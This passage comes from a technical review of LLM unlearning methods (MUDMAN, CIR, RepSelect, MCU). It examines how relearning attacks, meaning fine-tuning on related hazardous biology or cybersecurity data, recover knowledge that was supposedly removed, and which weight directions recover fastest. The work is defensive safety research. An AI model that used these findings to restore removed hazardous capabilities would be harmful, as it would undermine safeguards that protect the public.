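Dine and colleagues got mixed results with image classifiers. In one experiment, they made a model unlearn a tenth of its training images by retraining it with random labels on those images. Accuracy on the retain set was 98.76% with the sign mask and 99.24% without it, both up from 98.63% before unlearning. But the mask brought the amount of forgetting closer to what was intended. With the mask, accuracy on the forgotten images was 2.3 points above that of a model retrained without those images, compared with 4.6 points when the mask was not used.

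The other experiment, in which test accuracy collapsed, combined gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. With the mask, accuracy fell from 99.74% to 88.57% on the retain set and from 97.98% to 48.67% on the forgotten images. A retrained model would score 46 points higher on the forgotten images, so the masked method had forgotten far too much.

Dine and colleagues blame noisy signs, which let harmful updates through. This is hard to accept as the full explanation, because they fixed the problem with a looser mask. Their replacement mask estimates, for each weight, the probability that the true gradients agree in sign, and it brought retain accuracy back to 99.53%. The plain mask is equivalent to a threshold of 50% on that probability, but the replacement used 30% by default. Given the same gradients, it therefore updates every weight that the plain mask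 would update, and others too.

A more likely cause is that their mask applies to the combined update, so it removes both the retain and unlearning gradients wherever their signs conflict. The retain gradient had a weight of 0.95 and the unlearning gradient 0.05. Without the mask, the retain gradient would have held back unlearning at the conflicting weights, and the looser threshold restores some of this effect. MUDMAN and SAGO both keep the retain gradient at those weights. The collapse is therefore weaker evidence against MUDMAN's rule than it first appears, though it suggests that a mask alone cannot replace training on the retain set.

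### Individual weights or whole rows and columns

Sondej and Yang, who also co-wrote MUDMAN, make the most direct criticism of masking individual weights. They argue that damage spans whole rows and columns of a weight matrix, so a filter that checks each weight separately will miss some of it.

The pattern follows from how a gradient arises. For a single token, the gradient at row $i$ and column $j$ is $g_i a_j$, where $a_j$ is one element of the layer's input and $g_i$ is the gradient at one element of its output. A large $g_i$ therefore produces a stripe along a row, and a large $a_j$ a stripe down a column. If a retain token has the gradient $g'_i a'_j$, the mask keeps the weight when

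$$(g_i g'_i)(a_j a'_j) > 0.$$

If $g'_i$ has the opposite sign on another text, the sign rule gives the opposite result for every weight in row $i$. A mask built from one text can therefore be wrong for an entire row on another, even if the same rows account for most of the damage in both.

Sondej and Yang illustrate this with the gradient for unlearning "The capital of France is Paris". They measured how much the update also unlearned a paraphrase, "France's capital is Paris", as intended, and how much it disrupted "The capital of Spain is Madrid" as a side effect. They used a third fact, that Rome is the capital of Italy, to decide what to filter out. When they filtered individual weights, the disruption was 33% as large as the intended transfer to the paraphrase. Filtering whole rows and columns reduced this to 5%. Row and column filtering also saves memory, because it can work on the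 layer's inputs and output gradients, which are smaller than the full matrix of updates.

This very small demonstration covers one fact to unlearn, one fact to protect and a slice of one weight matrix. The guide was a single fact, whereas MUDMAN averages retain gradients over many batches, which should make MUDMAN's signs more reliable. A ratio doesn't measure how much unlearning survives the filter, so a rule that removed nearly everything could still score well. The two capitals are also a hard case, since Sondej and Yang found that unlearning the French fact unlearned the Spanish one 84% as strongly. In *RepSelect*, where Sondej and colleagues repeat the demonstration, the overlap with facts such as "water contains hydrogen" was only 7–10%.

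Neither paper reran MUDMAN with rows and columns in place of individual weights. Both acknowledge that filtering individual weights significantly reduces disruption, so their objection is that too much disruption remains.

The MUDMAN paper also reports a result that seems to suggest the opposite. When Sondej and colleagues tried deleting parts of the model directly, choosing individual weights worked "dramatically better" than choosing whole neurons, and they concluded that neurons were too coarse a unit. The two results don't strictly conflict, because deleting a neuron removes everything it does, while filtering a row out of an update leaves that row of the model unchanged. But together they make it risky to generalise from either one about the right unit for a mask.

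Directions may be a better unit to filter than weights, rows or columns. The sign rule's result depends on the axes used for the comparison, whereas projection gives the same result if all the axes are rotated together. *Geometric-disentangelment Unlearning* (2025) combines the two ideas by removing the part of the update that lies along directions important to the retain set, then restoring the components whose signs indicate that they would lower the retain loss. In their later methods, Sondej and Yang also switched from rows and columns to directions that combine many elements of a layer's input, because a single element helps to encode several things at once.

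## Does avoiding collateral damage make unlearning resist relearning?

The MUDMAN team hoped that unlearning that avoids collateral damage would also be harder to reverse. Experiments on two later methods from the same researchers, CIR and RepSelect, test this idea more strictly than the MUDMAN ablation did. Another group has since tested CIR.

### Removed or only hidden?

In the MUDMAN ablation, the forget loss could fall during the attack because the training uncovered knowledge the model still had, or because it taught the knowledge again. Counting training steps doesn't reveal which happened, because no one knows how many steps a model would need to relearn knowledge it had truly lost.

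The test that Deeb and Roger devised avoids this problem, because the attacker fine-tunes on one group of unlearned facts, T, and the score covers only a second, independent group, V. Formally, they call a fact removed if the unlearned weights $U(\theta)$ carry no information about its answer $Y$, so that the mutual information $I(U(\theta), Y)$ is zero. They can't measure this directly, so they use a ratio instead:

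$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after the attack}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after the same attack}}$$

They used randomly generated birthdays to check that a model doesn't learn the facts in V from those in T. After training on T, a model that had never seen any of the birthdays scored at most 31.2% on V, compared with 25% for guessing. Their attacker also tried six learning rates and kept the best result, while the attacker in each MUDMAN experiment used a single fixed rate.

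The test does not always find hidden knowledge. When Deeb and Roger first taught a model the birthdays by fine-tuning and then unlearned them, two of their three methods had recovery rates below 35%. Every method had a high recovery rate only when the knowledge came from pre-training. In an experiment on the dates of historical events, they applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, and the attack still recovered much of the lost accuracy. Unlearning can therefore do heavy damage without removing the knowledge, but this doesn't mean that keeping the damage low ensures removal.

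Passing the test wouldn't prove removal either. A method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, and then training on T might not uncover V. The test also doesn't suit skills such as writing Python, because training on some examples helps with the others, so it could cover only the biology part of MUDMAN's ablation. In the MUDMAN paper, Sondej and colleagues suggest using the test to settle whether their techniques truly remove capabilities, but they did not run it.

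### CIR and the 0.1% threshold

Sondej and Yang did use this kind of attack in September 2025, when they introduced CIR (Collapse of Irrelevant Representations). CIR is based on the idea that most of what a model represents while reading a dangerous fact also occurs in many other texts. For each MLP it trains, the algorithm collects the vectors that enter the module and the gradients at its output. It then finds the directions in which each set of vectors varies most, called principal components, and removes them before computing the weight update. For an input vector $a$ with average $m$, the calculation is

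$$a' = a - (a \cdot \hat m)\,\hat m, \qquad a_{\text{pure}} = a' - \sum_{k=1}^{K} (a' \cdot v_k)\, v_k,$$

where $\hat m$ is the average scaled to length 1 and the $v_k$ are the principal components. Sondej and Yang removed 24 components from the inputs and 36 from the gradients. What remains should be mostly specific to individual facts.

CIR keeps MUDMAN's normalisation but drops the sign mask and the adversary. It also uses a new unlearning loss, which pushes each MLP's output to be orthogonal to its original output. CIR can therefore show whether unlearning with little disruption tends to last, but not whether the sign mask is a good way to limit disruption.

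The main evidence is a set of 50 unlearning runs on Llama-3.1-8B. In each run, Sondej and Yang recorded the WMDP accuracy when the retain loss had risen by 0.1%, continued unlearning past that point, and then attacked the model. The attack usually reversed the forgetting that happened after that point, but it never raised accuracy above the recorded level.

The pattern is striking, but all 50 runs used variants of CIR on one dataset. Sondej and Yang also found the threshold by trial and error, as the highest value for which the pattern held, so the same runs can't confirm it. A fair test would apply the 0.1% limit to new runs with other methods.

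Timing is another possible explanation. Disruption builds up during a run, so the forgetting that happens without disruption comes first, and later updates might be easier to reverse for some other reason. *RepSelect* reports that longer runs produced more forgetting before the attack but less resistance to it, which fits either explanation. An experiment could separate the two by causing the same disruption early in some runs and late in others.

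A simpler objection is that accuracy may have reached chance level, leaving nothing more to gain. Sondej and Yang answer this well. When they let CIR disrupt the model by up to 1% instead of 0.1%, accuracy after the attack barely improved, even though the probability of generating the harmful answer kept falling during unlearning.

If the threshold applies to other methods, MUDMAN allowed far too much disruption. Its forget-loss experiments let the retain loss rise by up to 0.05. For a retain loss of 2.5, that is 2%, twenty times the CIR threshold of 0.1%. The MUDMAN team chose 0.05 to allow for random fluctuations in the loss, which would make a 0.1% limit hard to apply in those experiments.

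Sondej and Yang also use the threshold to explain why Deeb and Roger found so little robustness, saying that Deeb and Roger allowed the retain loss to rise by 5%. Deeb and Roger actually allowed a 5% fall in accuracy on the retain set, which is a different measure. The explanation remains untested.

In the main comparison, CIR lowered accuracy after the attack 80 times as much as the best baseline on biology and 30 times as much on cybersecurity. The baselines were Gradient Difference, which combines the sign-flipped loss with a retain loss, and Circuit Breakers, which disrupts the model's internal representations. With a 0.1% limit on the rise in WikiText loss, neither lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, so Sondej and Yang raised their limit to 3%. The ratios are so large partly because the baselines barely lowered accuracy.

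### Recovery with almost no measured damage

In May 2026, a separate group (Xiao, Xu and colleagues) tested CIR on the same model with the same kind of attack in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They also proposed MCU (Minor Component Unlearning), which removes the leading directions from the representations before computing the unlearning loss. CIR removes them later, when it computes the update, so the two methods can be combined. Before unlearning, the model scored 57.6% on cybersecurity and 64.0% on biology.

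| Questions | Method | Rise in WikiText loss | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CIR's loss alone | 13.2% | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| Cybersecurity | CIR | 0.1% | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| Cybersecurity | CIR with MCU | 0.1% | 25.9 | 31.6 |
| Biology | CIR's loss alone | 36.4% | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| Biology | CIR | 0.1% | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| Biology | CIR with MCU | 0.1% | 22.8 | 26.4 |

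CIR's filtering greatly reduced recovery. Without it, the attack recovered nearly all the lost accuracy on cybersecurity and most of it on biology. CIR still allowed cybersecurity accuracy to rise by 17 points. Part of that rise only brought the model back to the 25% it would get by guessing, which leaves about 12 points of real recovery, compared with about 5 on biology. The rise in cybersecurity accuracy also depended on the model. It was 4.0 points for Gemma2-9B and 13.7 for Qwen3-8B.

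Sondej and Yang had already seen substantial recovery on cybersecurity and suspected that some questions were easy to guess. The correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the questions where the attack raised accuracy, compared with 14% of the others. This may also explain some of the recovery in the later test by Xiao and colleagues, which used the same set of questions.

The later test doesn't strictly refute the 0.1% rule. Sondej and Yang defined the rule by the loss on the retain set, which in these experiments was text from the same field as the forget set. Xiao and colleagues used the loss on WikiText, a set of general encyclopedia text, to decide when to stop unlearning. The loss on cybersecurity text may have risen by more than 0.1% while the WikiText loss hardly moved. Even so, a developer who used WikiText to check for damage would have wrongly concluded that the forgetting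 was safe.

A more informative comparison uses models with nearly equal forgetting and measured damage. Xiao and colleagues saved the model after every epoch and picked versions with almost the same accuracy before the attack. On cybersecurity, the attack raised accuracy from 23.6% to 38.9% for CIR alone, but only from 23.9% to 32.6% for CIR with MCU. Both models' WikiText loss was within 0.1% of its original value. On biology, accuracy after the attack was 29.6% for CIR alone and 25.4% for CIR with MCU. Low damage on general text therefore doesn't determine how well forgetting lasts.

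More measured damage didn't always mean more recovery, either. Xiao and colleagues combined CIR with sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a model so that small changes to its weights have less effect. On cybersecurity, the combination raised the WikiText loss by 0.5%, but accuracy after the attack was only 28.5%. On biology, it did slightly worse than CIR alone.

### Why some directions recover faster

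Xiao and colleagues think that what matters is which directions in the model's representations the unlearning changes. In their measurements, ordinary unlearning mostly altered the few directions with the highest variance, and the attack often reversed more than 90% of those changes. Their simplified model of fine-tuning, which assumes that representations respond linearly to small weight changes, predicts that after $t$ steps the attack will have reversed a share

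$$\rho_k(t) \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\, t}$$

of the change in direction $k$, where $\sigma_k^2$ is that direction's variance and $c$ is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance takes a hundred times as many steps to recover to the same extent.

According to this formula alone, the knowledge only returns more slowly, because the recovered share approaches 1 in every direction if the attacker trains long enough. Xiao and colleagues argue that real recovery would stall, because low-variance directions carry details specific to single examples, and gradients from other examples would mostly cancel there. This is close to the reasoning behind Deeb and Roger's test, in which facts in V can't be inferred from facts in T.

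As a control, they also had MCU remove the same number of random or lower-ranked directions instead of the leading ones. MMLU and WikiText results hardly changed, but the choice of directions affected resistance to the attack. Accuracy on cybersecurity after the attack was 37.6% when MCU removed random directions and 36.9% when it removed lower-ranked ones, compared with 31.6% when it removed the leading ones.

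### RepSelect and equal disruption budgets

RepSelect (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, June 2026; accepted to EACL 2027) follows a similar principle. It adds up the unlearning gradients over the forget set, finds their strongest directions by singular value decomposition, shrinks the update along those directions, and then changes the weights once.

Sondej and colleagues compared it with five other methods on three models and five datasets, which covered hazardous biology, cybersecurity, facts about real people, animal abuse and sycophancy. They limited the disruption from every method to a KL divergence of 0.01 between the original and unlearned models' predictions on WikiText. KL divergence counts any change in the predicted probabilities, even those that don't make the predictions worse. After unlearning, the attacker fine-tuned the models on texts that the final test didn't use.

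In all 15 combinations of model and dataset, RepSelect lowered the probability of the unwanted answers after the attack at least four times as much as the best baseline did. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B on biology suggest that this advantage came mostly from more forgetting, rather than more durable forgetting. Before the attack, the average probability per token of the correct answer was 16.0% for the original model, 13.7% after unlearning with NPO and 2.0% after unlearning with RepSelect. After the attack, the figures were 16.8%, 14.8% and 3.8%. Compared with the original model each time, 2.0 of NPO's 2.3 points of forgetting survived the attack, as did 13.0 of RepSelect's 14.0. RepSelect produced six times as much forgetting within the budget, but NPO's forgetting lasted almost as well. This fits the idea that forgetting with little disruption survives.

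The results on animal abuse don't fit that idea. Several baselines produced about as much forgetting as RepSelect within the same disruption budget. On Llama, NPO lowered the probability of the harmful answers from 15.6% to 12.4%, and RepSelect lowered it to 12.8%. Relearning then completely reversed the baselines' gains but left RepSelect with a modest advantage over the original model.

The attack still raised RepSelect's probability of harmful answers to 17.8%, higher than the original model's before any attack. The experiment also cannot show whether the baselines had hidden cruelty or removed it. Training a model on cruel answers to some questions makes it cruel in general, so the attacker may have taught the tendency again from scratch. Deeb and Roger's argument does not apply here because it requires independent facts, and examples of a tendency are not independent.

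The other difficulty is that RepSelect resisted relearning better when it was allowed more disruption. As Sondej and colleagues raised the KL limit from 0.003 to 0.3 on biology, RepSelect's answer probability after the attack fell from 7.7% to 0.5%, while all the baselines stayed above 11%. If forgetting that comes with disruption were generally reversible, the looser limits should have brought little lasting benefit.

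At the loosest limits, general damage may explain some of the fall. The model's MMLU accuracy dropped from 71.3% to 61.4% at a limit of 0.1 and to 49.4% at 0.3, and a model that damaged may have trouble relearning anything. But the answer probability was already down to 3.8% at the standard limit of 0.01, and MMLU accuracy stayed around 69–70% up to a limit of 0.03. In that range, allowing more disruption made the forgetting more lasting with little general damage.

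### Damage as a symptom

In *RepSelect*, the team therefore shifted its focus from how much damage unlearning does to where it changes the model. They simulated an attack on Llama-3.1-8B and measured how the weight updates were distributed over the leading directions of the model's activations on the forget set. The top 50 directions accounted for 33–41% of the baselines' updates, 34% of the attacker's and only about 6% of RepSelect's. These percentages are for one layer and count only the part of each update that lay in the directions they analysed.

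A correlation like this could have other causes, so the team also confined unlearning to one band of directions at a time. Updates in the lower-variance bands generally caused more forgetting and left less for an attacker to recover. An attacker who knows this might target those directions too. Sondej and colleagues simulated such an attack on biology, and it raised the answer probability to only 2.7%, compared with 3.8% for ordinary fine-tuning.

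This account explains most of the earlier results. The top 50 directions carry 36% of the variance in the model's activations on the retain set, so changing them tends to cause disruption and is easy to reverse. A method that avoids disruption will therefore often, though not necessarily, produce more durable forgetting. Retraining can repair the damage, and gradient projection can offset harmful changes with helpful ones, so a method may keep its measured disruption low while working mainly in the directions an attacker will restore.

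The sign rule may or may not steer unlearning away from shared directions. It blocks changes that would hurt the retain set, which could help, but it checks each weight separately and doesn't account for directions. Sondej and colleagues didn't measure where sign-masked updates end up. Doing so would take fairly little compute and give a better idea of whether MUDMAN's forgetting should last.

### When bringing out the behaviour helps

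RepSelect keeps a simplified version of MUDMAN's adversary. Before computing the update, it trains a small LoRA adapter on the forget set for one epoch to bring out the unwanted behaviour, and it discards the adapter afterwards. Leaving out this step made no difference on the two WMDP datasets, but it reduced the benefit by 14–66% on animal abuse, sycophancy and facts about real people. RepSelect suggests that WMDP knowledge shows up without this step, while harmful tendencies stay mostly suppressed until something draws them out.

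MUDMAN showed the opposite pattern. Its adversary clearly helped on WMDP-Bio but not on cruelty unlearning. A difference in timing might explain the WMDP results. MUDMAN keeps training adversaries throughout a long run, so they can reactivate knowledge that earlier unlearning steps made dormant. RepSelect trains its adapter once, before any unlearning, and makes only a single update, so there is no dormant knowledge to reactivate.

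That doesn't explain the cruelty results, because bringing out a suppressed tendency should have helped MUDMAN too. The two methods also differ in their models, losses and choice of weights, and neither paper tries the other's adversary. For now, the MUDMAN paper's suggestion that tendencies are "shallower" than knowledge looks doubtful as a general explanation.

### No direct test of MUDMAN

None of these experiments includes the sign rule. Neither CIR nor RepSelect lists MUDMAN or TAR among its baselines, although the same researchers developed MUDMAN and would have had its code. Xiao and colleagues also omit MUDMAN and TAR from their comparison. A single query on one preprint server, for preprints posted since July 2025, found no rerun of the MUDMAN ablation and no benchmark that includes MUDMAN. This search could have missed a replication, particularly one published only on a forum or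 in a code repository.
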